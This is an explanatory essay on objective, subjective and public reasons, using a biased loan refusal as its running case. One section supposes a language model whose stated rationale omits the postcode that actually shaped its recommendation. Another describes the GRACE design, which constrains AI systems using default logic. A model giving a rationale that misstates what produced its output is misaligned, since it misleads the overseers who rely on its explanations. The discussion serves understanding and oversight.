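# Objective, subjective and public reasons for acting, and how they apply to an AI system's stated rationale

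## Four questions about one decision

A reason for acting is a consideration that bears on what someone does or ought to do. People talk about a reason *to* sell a car, the owner's reason *for* selling it, and the reason *why* the sale fell through, and each phrase can refer to a different fact. Plato and Aristotle wrote about how people act in the light of reasons, and in the eighteenth century David Hume and Immanuel Kant gave opposing accounts of how far the faculty of Reason can guide conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), philosophers have turned over the past sixty years from that faculty to the reasons that guide or justify particular actions.

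Logins (2022), in *Stage Setting*, traces the modern interest in reasons for acting to a dispute about causes. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein held that explaining an action by the agent's reasons differs in kind from explaining an event by its causes. Donald Davidson answered in 1963 that the reasons for which people act are among the causes of their actions. From the 1990s, Derek Parfit, Thomas Scanlon and others focused instead on facts that favour an action whatever the agent wants or thinks. These debates produced distinctions that apply wherever somebody gives grounds for a decision. AI systems now produce such grounds too, in text that accompanies their answers.

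### The loan case

Suppose a man who earns 48,000 a year applies to a bank for a loan, but someone has mistyped his income as 18,000 in the bank's file. The loan officer reads the file and believes it. Under the bank's guidance, an income of 18,000 counts against a loan of this size but doesn't rule it out, so the decision is hers. She bases that decision on his postcode. She would have approved the loan on the same file if he had lived across town, and she would have refused it at his actual address even if the file had shown 48,000. She turns him down and sends him a letter citing low income.

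Someone looking into this refusal can ask which facts favoured lending, what the officer's beliefs supported, what caused the refusal, and what justification the officer gave. The four answers are different kinds of reason.

The facts that favoured lending are **objective reasons**, which are facts that count for or against an action whether or not the agent knows them. The applicant's income of 48,000 favoured the loan even though nobody at the bank was aware of it. It is a *pro tanto* reason, meaning that it has some weight but other reasons, such as heavy debts, could outweigh it. Philosophers use "normative reason" for what Scanlon calls "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. Here, "normative reason" without a qualifier means an objective one.

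The question of what the officer's beliefs supported is about **subjective reasons**, also called apparent reasons. A subjective reason is something in the agent's view of the situation, true or false, that makes an action reasonable from that view. Schroeder's *Having reasons* (2007) uses an example from Bernard Williams to explain how these differ from objective reasons. Bernie, a guest at a party, has asked for a gin and tonic and thinks he is holding one, but his glass is full of petrol. That fact is an excellent reason to put the glass down, though Bernie doesn't know it. Yet if he takes a sip, nobody will think he did so for no reason, and if he felt no inclination to drink, his thinking would be open to criticism, given what he wants and believes. A well-informed friend listing the points for and against taking a sip would not count Bernie's belief that it is gin as a point in favour.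 Schroeder concludes that "reason" has two senses here, and that subjective reasons are not simply the objective reasons the agent knows about, since Bernie has a subjective reason to drink although no fact favours drinking.

The officer is in Bernie's position with respect to the income. She believed that the applicant earned 18,000, and from her perspective this counted in favour of refusing. Whiting says in *Keep Things in Perspective* that the facts give objective reasons, and a person's perspective on the facts gives subjective ones. Writers differ over what the perspective includes. Schroeder looks to what the agent believes, while Logins defines subjective reasons by the agent's evidence. Both views give the same result in the loan case, because the officer's evidence was the file and she believed it. If the file had been correct and she had misread it, her belief would have supported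 refusal but her evidence would not have.

An **explanatory reason** is anything that explains why an act occurred, including causes the agent never considered. A **motivating reason** is, more narrowly, the consideration in the light of which an agent in fact acts. The postcode is certainly an explanatory reason for the refusal, but the story does not say whether it is also the officer's motivating reason. She may have thought that people from that district do not repay, and refused him in the light of that thought. Or the address may have influenced her judgement without her noticing, in which case she might sincerely say that she acted on his low income. Logins describes a case of the second kind, in which an employer picks candidate A in the light of A's having all the skills for the job, though candidate B has the same skills. Arguably, the skills do not explain why A got the job and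 B did not, while a bias against B that the employer would never acknowledge does. Logins presents this as something one might think rather than as settled, and he allows that the line between motivating and explanatory reasons is harder to draw if people can act for reasons without first deliberating.

The consideration in the letter is a **public reason**, meaning a consideration offered to others to justify an act. A public reason need not be true or have influenced the act. If something else produced the choice and the person constructed the justification afterwards, the justification is a *rationalisation*.

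| Question | Kind of reason | Answer in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts favoured lending? | Objective reason | The applicant earns 48,000 |
| What did the officer's beliefs support? | Subjective reason | He earns 18,000 (false, but she believed it), which supported refusing |
| What produced the refusal? | Explanatory reason; also her motivating reason if she refused in the light of it | The applicant's postcode |
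| What did she offer as justification? | Public reason | The bank refused because his income is low |

The second and fourth answers are easy to confuse because both concern low income. The officer's subjective reason is only that the applicant earns little, and she had grounds for believing this because it was in the file. The letter contains a further claim, that the bank refused him *because* he earns little. This further claim is false whatever the file contains, and checking whether she was honest about his income would not reveal that.

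These two mistakes need different corrections. If the applicant sends in his payslips and the bank corrects the file, the officer's beliefs will match the facts and the letter will need a new sentence. But the refusal may well stand, because his postcode won't have changed.

In an ordinary refusal, the four answers are the same. The applicant earns 18,000, the officer believes this, she refuses for that reason, and she states it in the letter. Cases like this probably explain why we can use the word "reason" for all four without much confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which two of the answers can match or differ. Reducing child obesity may be both a reason for a Chancellor to tax sugary drinks and her reason for doing so. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child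 obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it isn't why she introduces it.

Philosophers disagree about how fundamental these divisions are. Jonathan Dancy holds the influential view that "normative" and "motivating" show which question someone is asking about a consideration, rather than naming two sorts of thing, and that one consideration can answer both questions. Others have held that normative reasons are facts in the world and motivating reasons are states of the agent's mind. The loan case does not require a choice between these views, only that the questions differ and that an answer to one may not answer another.

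### Other uses of "objective", "subjective" and "public"

Older and rival uses of these words cause trouble for anyone who reads the literature.

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), used "subjective" and "objective" to distinguish reasons by *whose* they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* entry on agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons sets out his formula, in which every reason corresponds to a general principle: for every person *p* and every event *A*, if *R* is true of *A*, then *p* has a prima facie reason to promote *A*. *R* is the feature that makes the event worth promoting. If *R* is "will make someone happy", the description does not mention *p*, so everyone who is in a position to help has the same aim, and Nagel called the reason objective. If *R* is "will make *p*'s friend happy", the description mentions *p*, so each person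 has a different aim, and Nagel called the reason subjective. Parfit renamed the two kinds "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative" in 1984, and Nagel adopted those terms in 1986.

Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, compares Nagel's subjective reasons to personal property and his objective reasons to common property, and points out that "subjective" in his sense did not mean unreal or illusory. His distinction is independent of the one in the loan case. Suppose the officer promised the applicant an answer by Friday and has since forgotten. Her promise gives her a reason to write by Friday but gives her colleagues none, so the reason is agent-relative, or subjective in Nagel's sense. It is still objective in the sense defined above, because it holds whether or not she remembers the promise.

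Mixing up the two vocabularies can turn a serious thesis into an absurd one. Nagel wrote that his early book established "that there are objective reasons corresponding to all subjective ones". He meant that if I have a reason to want my pain to stop, other people have a reason to stop it too. He later withdrew this as a general thesis. In the vocabulary of the loan case, the same words would mean that for every false belief, some fact favours acting on it, and Bernie's glass of petrol is a counterexample.

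Some writers also call reasons "subjective" when they depend on the agent's desires, and use "subjectivism" for the theory that all reasons do. That theory is about what makes a fact a reason, and it leaves open whether the agent must know the fact. Schroeder's character Ronnie likes to dance but does not know that there will be dancing at tonight's party. On a simple desire-based theory, the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go because it helps to explain why going would get him something he wants. This desire-based reason is objective, but it is not one of Ronnie's subjective reasons because he does not know about the dancing. Conversely, someone who thinks that reasons come from what is valuable, not from desire, can still agree that the officer's false belief made refusal look reasonable.

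"Public" has at least three meanings. In the loan case it means offered to others. Christine Korsgaard uses it more generally in her lectures *The Sources of Normativity* (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, online edition, 2024), where she argues, by analogy with Wittgenstein's argument against a private language, that reasons are the kind of thing people can share. A consideration that the officer never mentions could be public in Korsgaard's sense, though not in the first, because the officer could have told somebody and reasoned about it with them.

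John Rawls uses the term more narrowly, in political philosophy. **Rawlsian public reason** is the idea that the use of state power must be justified by considerations that citizens can reasonably be expected to accept. Rawls required this because "political power is always coercive power", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*. According to the encyclopedia's *Public Reason*, he applied the idea to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, not to every question before a legislature. It does not cover a bank's letter about one loan, though the letter still offers a public reason in the plain sense, and a bad one. A government could not meet Rawls's standard just by announcing its grounds, because they would also have to be grounds that citizens could reasonably be expected to accept.

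### When a language model recommends the refusal

A language model is a program that generates text by repeated prediction. Its developers start with a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers on a huge body of writing until the network is good at predicting which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Further training makes the program useful for answering requests. To write an answer, it computes a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Many models write out intermediate steps, called the **chain of thought**, before the final answer. These steps can affect the answer because each piece already written becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose the bank gives the applicant's file to such a model, which writes a few lines about affordability and recommends refusal. The man's true income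 still favours lending. The recorded 18,000 still supports refusing, although it is a separate question whether a model has a view of the situation in the way the officer does. The postcode was also in the file, and it may have shifted the probabilities inside the network without being mentioned in the lines about affordability. Those lines are a **stated rationale**, which is any text in which a system gives grounds for its output, whether a chain of thought or a later explanation. The loan officer's manager can judge the rationale's **plausibility**, or how sensible it seems, just by reading it. To judge its **faithfulness**, or how accurately it describes what produced the output, the manager needs evidence from outside the text.

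## Objective reasons: the facts that favour an action

Whether the bank ought to have made the loan is a separate question from what the officer or the model wrote about the application. The answer depends on objective reasons, and getting from a fact to an answer takes several steps.

### From a fact to a verdict

The applicant's income of 48,000 a year bears on the loan, but most other facts about him do not. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026), a paper on designing artificial agents that act morally, illustrates the difference with someone choosing between buying a plane ticket and donating to Doctors Without Borders. The fact that people are dying because they have no doctor is a reason to donate, but the fact that the doctors are 179 cm tall on average is not.

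A fact that bears on a decision favours a particular act for a particular agent. A loan applicant's income is a reason for the bank to lend to him, but not for his neighbour to do so. We often call things like the weather or somebody's birthday reasons, but we can restate these claims with a "that" clause, as in "*that it will be sunny* is a reason to visit the coast". If it won't be sunny, the weather doesn't support the visit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why philosophers tend to hold that normative reasons are facts.

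Suppose the applicant also has heavy debts, which count against lending. There is then a pro tanto reason on each side, and someone has to weigh them. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that favouring comes in degrees, whereas an act is simply right or wrong. Weighing therefore turns reasons of different strengths into a verdict that has no degrees. The encyclopedia's example is a joke that is funny but will embarrass someone. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, you ought not to tell it. If neither reason defeats the other, you may tell it, but it is not the case that you ought to.

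Normative reasons have two roles. In their *deontic* role, they explain whether someone ought to do something, must do it or merely may. In their *deliberative* role, they are things it is appropriate to consider when deciding. Usually the same facts play both roles. For example, the fact that a joke will embarrass someone can make it wrong to tell, and a person who deliberates well would keep quiet for that reason. Philosophers disagree about whether facts the agent could not have known affect what the agent ought to do, but the two roles are distinct on either view.

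### What it is to favour an act

Scanlon and Parfit thought that nobody could explain favouring in more basic terms, because phrases like "counts in favour of" and "supports" only name the same relation again. One advantage of treating favouring as primitive is that the account covers reasons for attitudes such as fear as well as reasons for action. The fact that there will be an election can be a reason both to register to vote and to fear that things will get worse, and it seems to stand in the same relation to both. A theory that defines reasons through something specific to action will have trouble explaining the reason for fear.

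Treating favouring as primitive commits us to normative facts that no science describes. Expressivists avoid this commitment by holding that people who call something a reason are voicing a desire or a plan. In *Practical Reason*, Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) reply on behalf of those who accept such facts that anyone who reasons about what to believe also relies on reasons, and that reasons for belief are arguably just as normative as reasons for action. Someone who distrusts the idea of a reason to lend should then also distrust the idea of a reason to believe a scientific theory. Another difficulty remains, because if favouring is primitive, it is hard to see why the facts that settle what we ought to do are generally also the ones we should think about.

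John Broome defines reasons in terms of what people ought to do. His initial idea is that a reason explains why someone ought to do something, but this excludes reasons that are outweighed. If the debts mean that the bank ought not to lend, the income can't explain why it ought to lend. Broome therefore introduces the *weighing explanation*, which explains what someone ought to do by citing considerations for and against. On his account, a reason to act is any consideration on the "for" side of such an explanation. The income is on that side even when the bank ought to refuse, so it is still a reason to lend. But Broome must say what puts a consideration on the "for" side without appealing to favouring, or his definition is circular.

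On the *reasoning view*, a reason to act is a premise of good reasoning that leads to the act. Its recent defenders include Kieran Setiya, Jonathan Way and Conor McHugh, and Asarnow's *The Reasoning View and Defeasible Practical Reasoning* lists Bernard Williams, Gilbert Harman, Joseph Raz and Paul Grice as earlier ones. "He earns 48,000, so I'll approve the loan" looks like good reasoning, so the applicant's income is a reason to approve it. The view directly explains the deliberative role of reasons, and it extends easily to belief. In an example from Logins, the fact that John's car is parked in front of Mara's house is a good premise for concluding that John is there.

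It is difficult to specify which reasoning is good. Defining it as reasoning that responds correctly to reasons would be circular, because the view uses good reasoning to explain what reasons are. Reasoning can also go from good to bad when someone adds a premise. A loan officer who knows about an applicant's debts but reasons only from the applicant's income is reasoning badly, yet the income is still a reason to lend. Defenders of the view therefore need a notion of reasoning that is good within limits, and they have to specify those limits.

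Williams also tied reasons to what the agent wants. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), he argued that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably related to the person's *motivational set*. This set includes desires, loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response, and deliberation can add or remove elements. Motives that rest on false beliefs provide no reasons, so Williams concluded that the guest with the glass of petrol has no reason to drink it, although the guest thinks he does.

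Williams's main argument concerns Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that there is a reason for him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams assumes that any reason for action could be a reason someone acts on, and would then help to explain what that person did. But the family thinks its claim is true whatever Owen wants, and a truth of that kind can't explain his joining up unless he comes to believe it. Once he believes it, he has a new motive, and the reason is then connected to his motives after all. To defend their claim about Owen as he was before, his family would have to show that correct deliberation would give him this motive whatever motives he started with. Williams sees no way to show this, since Owen has no existing motive for the deliberation to start from.

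Some followers of Kant reply that sound deliberation leads everyone to the same moral conclusions, whatever their desires. Williams conceded that the argument leaves this possibility open, but he said that Kantians had to show it was true. His own position has the unwelcome consequence that someone who has no interest in his health, and could not come to have any by deliberating, has no reason to take medicine he needs. Williams accepted this, though he thought we can seldom know that anyone is really like that. The same problem arises for moral requirements that serve nothing a person cares about. It also affects the simpler desire-based theory that Schroeder illustrated with Ronnie and the dancing.

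Value-based theories avoid the problem by basing reasons on what is good instead of what is desired. In the simplest version, a reason is a fact that explains why an act would achieve a valuable end. Health is valuable, so the patient has a reason to take the medicine whether he cares or not. This version is less able to explain reasons that seem to serve no such end. If the loan officer promised to write by Friday, she seems to have a reason to do so even if the man has already borrowed elsewhere and will throw the letter away unread. Raz and others allow that reasons can involve other relations to what is valuable, such as respecting it. This may explain the reason to keep the promise, but it raises the question of why all these relations count as favouring.

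### Why weights do not simply add up

According to a simple theory of verdicts, we should give each reason a number, add up the numbers for and against each option, and choose the option with the highest total. This handles the joke well enough, but it has trouble with combinations of reasons. A payslip showing 48,000 is a reason to lend, and so is a letter from the employer giving the same figure. Together they are less than twice as strong as either one alone, because the letter mostly confirms what the payslip already established.

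The weight of a fact can also depend on other facts. A recent deposit of 10,000 in the man's account would normally favour lending to him, but if he borrowed the money last week, it counts against lending. One can keep the weights fixed in this example by saying that the real reason was the savings the deposit seemed to reveal, and that savings always count in favour. Doing this in general requires adding conditions to each reason until no further fact could change its weight.

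Sometimes one consideration removes another from the comparison. The philosopher John Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, uses Raz's example of Colin, who is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school provides a good education, but it is expensive and choosing it would undermine public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise gives him a reason not to base his decision on the harm to public education, though it neither counts in favour of the school nor reduces that harm. Raz calls this kind of reason an **exclusionary reason**.

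Some philosophers think that exclusion is just a kind of weighing. Stephen Perry describes it as the special case of treating a reason as having zero weight, and Dancy and Schroeder hold similar views. Horty himself developed a version in which exclusion lowers a reason's priority below a threshold. He points out that this would also exclude every weaker reason, and gives a case where that seems wrong. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders him not to, and a colonel tells him to ignore the major. Although the captain ranks below the major, the soldier should still obey the captain's order.

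In another of Horty's cases, the weaker reason does drop out. One mathematician claims to have proved a conjecture, a more reliable one claims to have disproved it, and a third warns that the second is too unreliable to trust. If the second is too unreliable, so is the first. Together, the two cases count strongly against the threshold version. They are weaker evidence against Perry, who could say that the colonel sets the weight of the major's order to zero and leaves the captain's unchanged. But adjusting reasons one at a time is very close to having a separate operation of exclusion.

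It often seems fine to do less than the best, because the best would be a heroic sacrifice or because another option is good enough. Adding up the reasons for each option and comparing the totals also rules this out, since it implies that we ought always to do whatever has the most support.

### The loan case in Horty's system

Horty's own system does without numbers. It uses **default rules**, which license a conclusion unless something interferes. "Birds fly" lets us conclude that Tweety flies, until we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Horty adapted the logic of such rules from earlier work by Reiter, as *The Logic of Reasons* (2018) explains. A theory in the basic system has three parts: a set of facts, a set of defaults, and a ranking of the defaults by priority. For the loan, the defaults and their ranking could be:

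- **Rule 1:** Income → Lend (if he earns 48,000, lend)
- **Rule 2:** Debts → not Lend (if he has heavy debts, do not lend)
- **Ranking:** Rule 1 < Rule 2 (Rule 2 is stronger)

To find the verdict, we pick a selection of the rules and work out which rules *bind* relative to it. A rule binds if it meets three conditions:

1. It is triggered: its premise follows from the facts together with the conclusions of the selected rules.
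2. It is not conflicted: those facts and conclusions do not imply the opposite of its own conclusion.
3. It is not defeated: no stronger triggered rule has a conclusion that contradicts it.

A selection is stable if it contains exactly the rules that bind relative to it. The verdict is whatever follows from the facts and the conclusions of a stable selection. (Horty adds a requirement to rule out defaults that support only themselves, such as "if A, then A", but neither loan rule does this.) With two rules, there are four selections to check.

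| Selection | Rules that bind when the only fact is Income | Rules that bind when the facts are Income and Debts |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
| Rule 1 | Rule 1 (stable) | None |
| Rule 2 | None | Rule 2 (stable) |
| Both rules | None | None |

When the only fact is his income, Rule 2 is not triggered and nothing opposes Rule 1. The only stable selection is Rule 1, so the bank ought to lend. Adding the debts triggers Rule 2, which is stronger and has the opposite conclusion, so it defeats Rule 1. The only stable selection is now Rule 2, so the bank ought not to lend. But Rule 1 is still triggered, and Horty identifies reasons with the premises of triggered default rules, so the income is still a reason to lend.

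Exclusion needs one more piece of notation. "Out(Rule 2)" means that Rule 2 is out of consideration, and a rule that is out cannot be triggered. Suppose the bank has promised applicants that it will ignore student debt, and all of this man's debts are student debt. We add the promise to the facts and introduce a third default:

- **Rule 3:** Promise → Out(Rule 2)

The stable selection is now Rules 1 and 3. Rule 3 excludes Rule 2, so nothing defeats Rule 1 and the verdict is again to lend. The bank's promise reversed the verdict even though the promise is not itself a reason to lend.

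Exclusion can also explain why some reasons depend on context. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but not for someone who has taken a drug that makes everything look red. Dancy used this kind of variation to argue for an extreme form of particularism, roughly the view that morality does not depend on general principles. Horty discusses the argument in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), and in his system the rule about looking red stays general while the drug triggers another general rule that excludes it. Context-dependence alone therefore doesn't show that there are no general principles, because general rules can produce it.

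If we remove the ranking and the bank's promise, {Rule 1} and {Rule 2} are each stable selections. Horty considers several responses. A cautious reasoner accepts only what every stable selection supports, and so reaches no verdict about the loan. On another reading, the bank ought to do whatever at least one stable selection supports, so it ought to lend and also ought not to, which is a genuine dilemma.

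The same problem arises in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for controlling AI systems. The design uses a version of Horty's logic to determine what an AI system may do. In the paper's example, an imaginary therapy assistant has a default to protect private data. A patient tells it that she is going to the park and will hurt herself. The only default that applies protects her location, so the assistant does nothing. An overseer objects, and the design's procedure adds a default to report foreseeable harm, ranked above privacy, which changes the verdict. But if the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene, a default to follow her wishes conflicts with the default to report, and neither is ranked above the other. The logic then permits both, so the choice is left to the AI system that the logic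 was meant to constrain.

Horty's logic shows what follows from a set of defaults, but not which defaults belong in the set. If somebody added "Postcode → not Lend" and ranked it above the rest, the system would derive a refusal just as correctly. To object to that rule, we would have to argue that living in a certain postcode doesn't count against lending, or that something excludes it from consideration. The first argument depends on what makes a fact favour an act.

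### Nate's surprise party

Williams's argument relied on the claim that a reason must be something someone could act for. The reasoning view has a similar implication, since a premise is something to reason from. Schroeder's example of Nate is a problem for both. Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones, and there is a surprise party waiting for him at home. A friend who knows this could truthfully tell him, "I can't say what it is, but there's a very good reason for you to go home." Yet Nate can't go home for that reason, because he would have to know about the party, and then it would no longer be a surprise.

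The loan officer didn't know that the applicant earned 48,000, but if someone had told her, she could have approved the loan for that reason. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person in an office whose car is several miles away. She can drive in the sense that she has the ability, but she can't drive right then. In the first, weaker sense, the officer could act on the applicant's true income. Nate can't act on the party even in that sense, because once he learns about it, the reason no longer exists.

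The most common reply is that the party is not really a reason for Nate to go home, although it makes going home good for him and gives his friends a reason to encourage him. That he would enjoy going home may be a reason for him, and he could act on it without learning about the party. This reply preserves both the principle and the verdict that Nate ought to go home. Its weakness is that he would enjoy going home only because of the party, and in most other cases we count the facts that explain why a person would enjoy something among the reasons to do it.

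Others accept that the party is a reason and loosen the requirement. Nate can go home on the advice of his friend, who gives it because of the party, so the party guides him indirectly. But loosening the requirement weakens its support for conclusions like Williams's. If another person's knowledge is enough to connect Nate with a reason, a supporter of Owen's family can ask why something similar would not be enough for Owen.

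Julia Markovits gives a different sort of case. Captain Sullenberger landed an airliner that had lost all thrust, and nobody died. He said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the lives at risk, and suggested that this would have distracted him. The danger to his passengers was surely a reason to land the plane as he did. Unlike Nate's reason, it would still have existed if he had thought about it, but thinking about it would have made him less likely to do what it favoured.

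Ralph Wedgwood concludes from examples of this kind that no single concept of a normative reason can play both the deontic and the deliberative role. He thinks we should separate the facts that determine what someone ought to do from the considerations that belong in that person's deliberation. The problem extends beyond surprise parties, since Sullenberger's situation is probably common in skilled work under pressure, where people often do best by concentrating on the task and not on why it matters.

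## Subjective reasons: the agent's own view of the facts

Like everyone, the loan officer had to decide based on how things looked to her. Philosophers have tried to define exactly when a person's view of the facts gives her a reason to act.

### The standard definition

Derek Parfit and Schroeder defined subjective reasons in similar ways. For Parfit, we have an apparent reason when we have beliefs whose truth would give us a real one. Schroeder required a person to believe something that is "the kind of thing, if true, to be an objective reason". Wodak (2017), in *Can Objectivists Account for Subjective Reasons?*, puts the shared idea into a formula, which in plain words is:

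> *p* is a subjective reason for someone to do something if and only if (a) she believes *p*, and (b) if *p* were true, it would be an objective reason for her to do it.

By this definition, the officer's false belief about the applicant's income gives her a subjective reason to refuse. She doesn't need an opinion about reasons. Earlier accounts by Scanlon and Niko Kolodny required one, since they tied rationality to a person's judgements about what is a reason. Parfit objected that young children respond sensibly to their situation before they have the concept of a reason, and that dogs and cats do so without ever having it. The standard definition avoids this problem, because a dog only has to believe there is food in the bowl to have a subjective reason.

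### When the belief comes true

The "if *p* were true" clause is a problem because supposing that *p* is true can change other facts that the definition may also depend on. Shope (1978) warned about definitions of this kind in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*.

In Wodak's example, Emiliano is taking an exam that asks him to name a true philosophical theory. A reliable friend has told him that error theory, the claim that there are no objective reasons, is true. Emiliano cares about giving a correct answer, so he writes "error theory". The theory is false and he fails, but his answer was sensible given what he believed. If his belief had been true, there would have been no objective reasons, and so none to write that answer. The definition therefore implies that his belief gave him no subjective reason to write it.

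One might reply that Emiliano's reason was that his friend recommended the answer. If that is a subjective reason, the definition implies that it is also an objective one, because the friend really did recommend the answer and so condition (b) holds in the actual world. Wodak thinks this is wrong. An all-knowing invigilator deciding whether to advise Emiliano to write "error theory" would consider whether the theory is true and give no weight to what the friend had said.

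In other cases, supposing that the belief is true changes too little. Whiting describes Keanu, who is on a bus with a bomb and can escape only by jumping through a window. Keanu correctly believes that the bomb will explode, but he doesn't know that someone has sprayed him with a powder that protects him from explosions. The powder undercuts his reason to jump, because the explosion can't hurt him, but it doesn't give him a reason to stay on the bus. Since his belief is already true and the explosion is not an objective reason to jump, the definition implies that he has no subjective reason to jump either, even though jumping is plainly the sensible thing to do.

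Whiting's first repair replaces the single belief with the whole situation as it appears to the person. A person has a subjective reason to act if she would have an objective reason to act were the facts as they appear to her. How things appear depends partly on what she doesn't believe. Keanu has no belief about any powder, so the situation as it appears to him includes none, and the explosion is a reason to jump.

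This repair fails when things could not be as they appear. Mary believes that Peter is Superman, that only Superman can save the world, and that Peter is wearing a necklace of kryptonite, which is deadly to Superman. She clearly has a subjective reason to take the necklace off him and none to leave it on. But Peter isn't Superman, and on a common view of identity he could not have been. On David Lewis's standard account, a statement of the form "if A were the case, C would be" is true whenever A is impossible. The repaired definition therefore implies that Mary has a subjective reason to leave the necklace on as well as one to take it off.

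Whiting's final definition therefore uses a different kind of "if", the kind in "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did". That statement is true because we know that somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is instead about how history would have gone, and it is probably false. On Whiting's definition, a person has a subjective reason to act when she can know *a priori*, meaning without further observation, that if things are as they appear to her, they give her an objective reason to act. Mary can work out in this way that she has a reason to take off the necklace, but she can't work out any reason to leave it on.

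Emiliano is still a counterexample, because he can also know a priori that if error theory is true, he has no objective reason to do anything. His case is unusual because his belief is about reasons themselves. For ordinary beliefs about incomes or bombs, Whiting's definition gives the right answers.

Sylvan (2015), in *What Apparent Reasons Appear To Be*, raises the more general difficulty that people differ in what they can do with the same information. Suppose Jones knows that P is true, and P logically implies Q, but only the greatest logicians could follow the proof. P is an objective reason to believe Q. Since Jones believes P, the standard definition gives him a subjective reason to believe Q, although believing Q would be a blind guess for him. Sylvan argues that becoming better at logic could help Jones, as could learning more facts.

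According to Sylvan, an apparent reason is an apparent fact that a person is drawn to treat as an objective reason because of their competence at recognising such reasons. This competence need not be infallible. Whiting can deal with Jones in another way, by letting what is a priori vary with a person's abilities. In his example, a man will receive a billion dollars if he types the trillionth prime number into a computer, but any other number will destroy the world. Since he can't calculate the prime, he has no subjective reason to type the correct digits.

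### The correction in the file

The officer in the original case believed what her file supported. Suppose instead that a colleague has written next to the printed figure, "Payslips checked, income is 48,000." The note is easy to see, but the officer ignores it and still believes the applicant earns 18,000.

| | Original file | File with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| His actual income | 48,000 | 48,000 |
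| Income her evidence supports | 18,000 | 48,000 |
| Income she believes he has | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Does low income give her a subjective reason to refuse, if belief is enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it, if her evidence decides? | Yes | No |

Whiting holds that only rational beliefs can make an act rational, so on this view the officer's belief gives her no subjective reason, because she ignored the note. Parfit disagreed about reasons for action, although he accepted a similar restriction on reasons for further beliefs. Both views have some merit. Since the officer believes the man earns 18,000, it would be odd for her to count his income in his favour. But she isn't justified in believing it, and if she appealed to her belief to defend the refusal, her manager could point to the note. It therefore helps to use separate terms and call her reason to refuse *belief-relative* but not *evidence-relative*.

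A person's evidence can also support a conclusion she can't draw. Logins gives the example of Ben, a game show contestant who must choose one of three doors. One hides a car and the other two hide goats. Ben picks door 1. The host must open a door that Ben did not choose and that hides a goat, and he opens door 2. Ben may now switch to door 3. His first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right, and the host's move does not change that, so the chance that the car is behind door 3 is 2/3. Ben knows all the rules, but like many real contestants he can't see that switching doubles his chances.

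Logins concludes that Ben has a subjective reason to switch but doesn't *possess* it, because he is not in a position to use it in deliberation. The officer is better placed than Ben because she only has to read the note. One could object that Ben's reasons are the rules and the host's move, and that a probability is not a further reason. Logins replies that this would rule out too many ordinary reasons. Climbers who know that a heavy storm is 80 per cent likely tomorrow surely have a reason not to set out for the summit.

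### Choosing the option that cannot be best

Many decisions involve uncertainty rather than a false belief. In 1991, Frank Jackson described a doctor whose patient has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor can't tell which is which.

We can assign illustrative values of 100 to a complete cure, 90 to partial relief and −1,000 to death. The *expected value* of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Assuming that drug A is certain to give relief:

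- **Drug A:** 1 × 90 = 90
- **Drug B:** (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × −1,000) = −450
- **Drug C:** (0.5 × −1,000) + (0.5 × 100) = −450

Drug A has by far the highest expected value, even though the doctor knows that it is not the best drug for this patient. With even odds, this holds for any value of death below 80, so the result does not depend on the exact figure. With death at −1,000, the doctor would have to be about 99.1 per cent sure that B was the cure before prescribing B made sense.

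In the miners case, which Parfit made well known, ten men are trapped together in one of two shafts and flood water is rising. The rescuers think the men are equally likely to be in either shaft. They have enough sandbags to block one shaft, which would keep it dry but send all the water into the other. If they block neither, the water will split between the shafts and one man will drown.

| Action | Saved if the men are in shaft A | Saved if they are in shaft B | Expected number saved |
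|---|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block shaft B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking neither shaft saves the most lives on average, yet it is certainly not the best option, since blocking the right shaft would save everyone. Blocking a shaft becomes the better choice only if the rescuers are more than 90 per cent sure the men are in it.

These cases show that what a person has most subjective reason to do depends on how good or bad each possible outcome is, as well as on how likely it is. This is not always the option most likely to be best. Drug A and leaving both shafts open have no chance of being best, yet they are the options the person has most subjective reason to choose.

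Uncertainty creates another problem for the standard definition. The definition can explain the reason to prescribe drug A, because the doctor correctly believes that A will bring relief. Wodak points out that discussions usually stop at cautious choices like this one. He describes Carla, who will die painlessly unless she takes a purple pill. She justifiably thinks the pill has a 50% chance of curing her and a 50% chance of killing her painfully. In fact, it would kill her. She has a subjective reason to take it but no objective reason.

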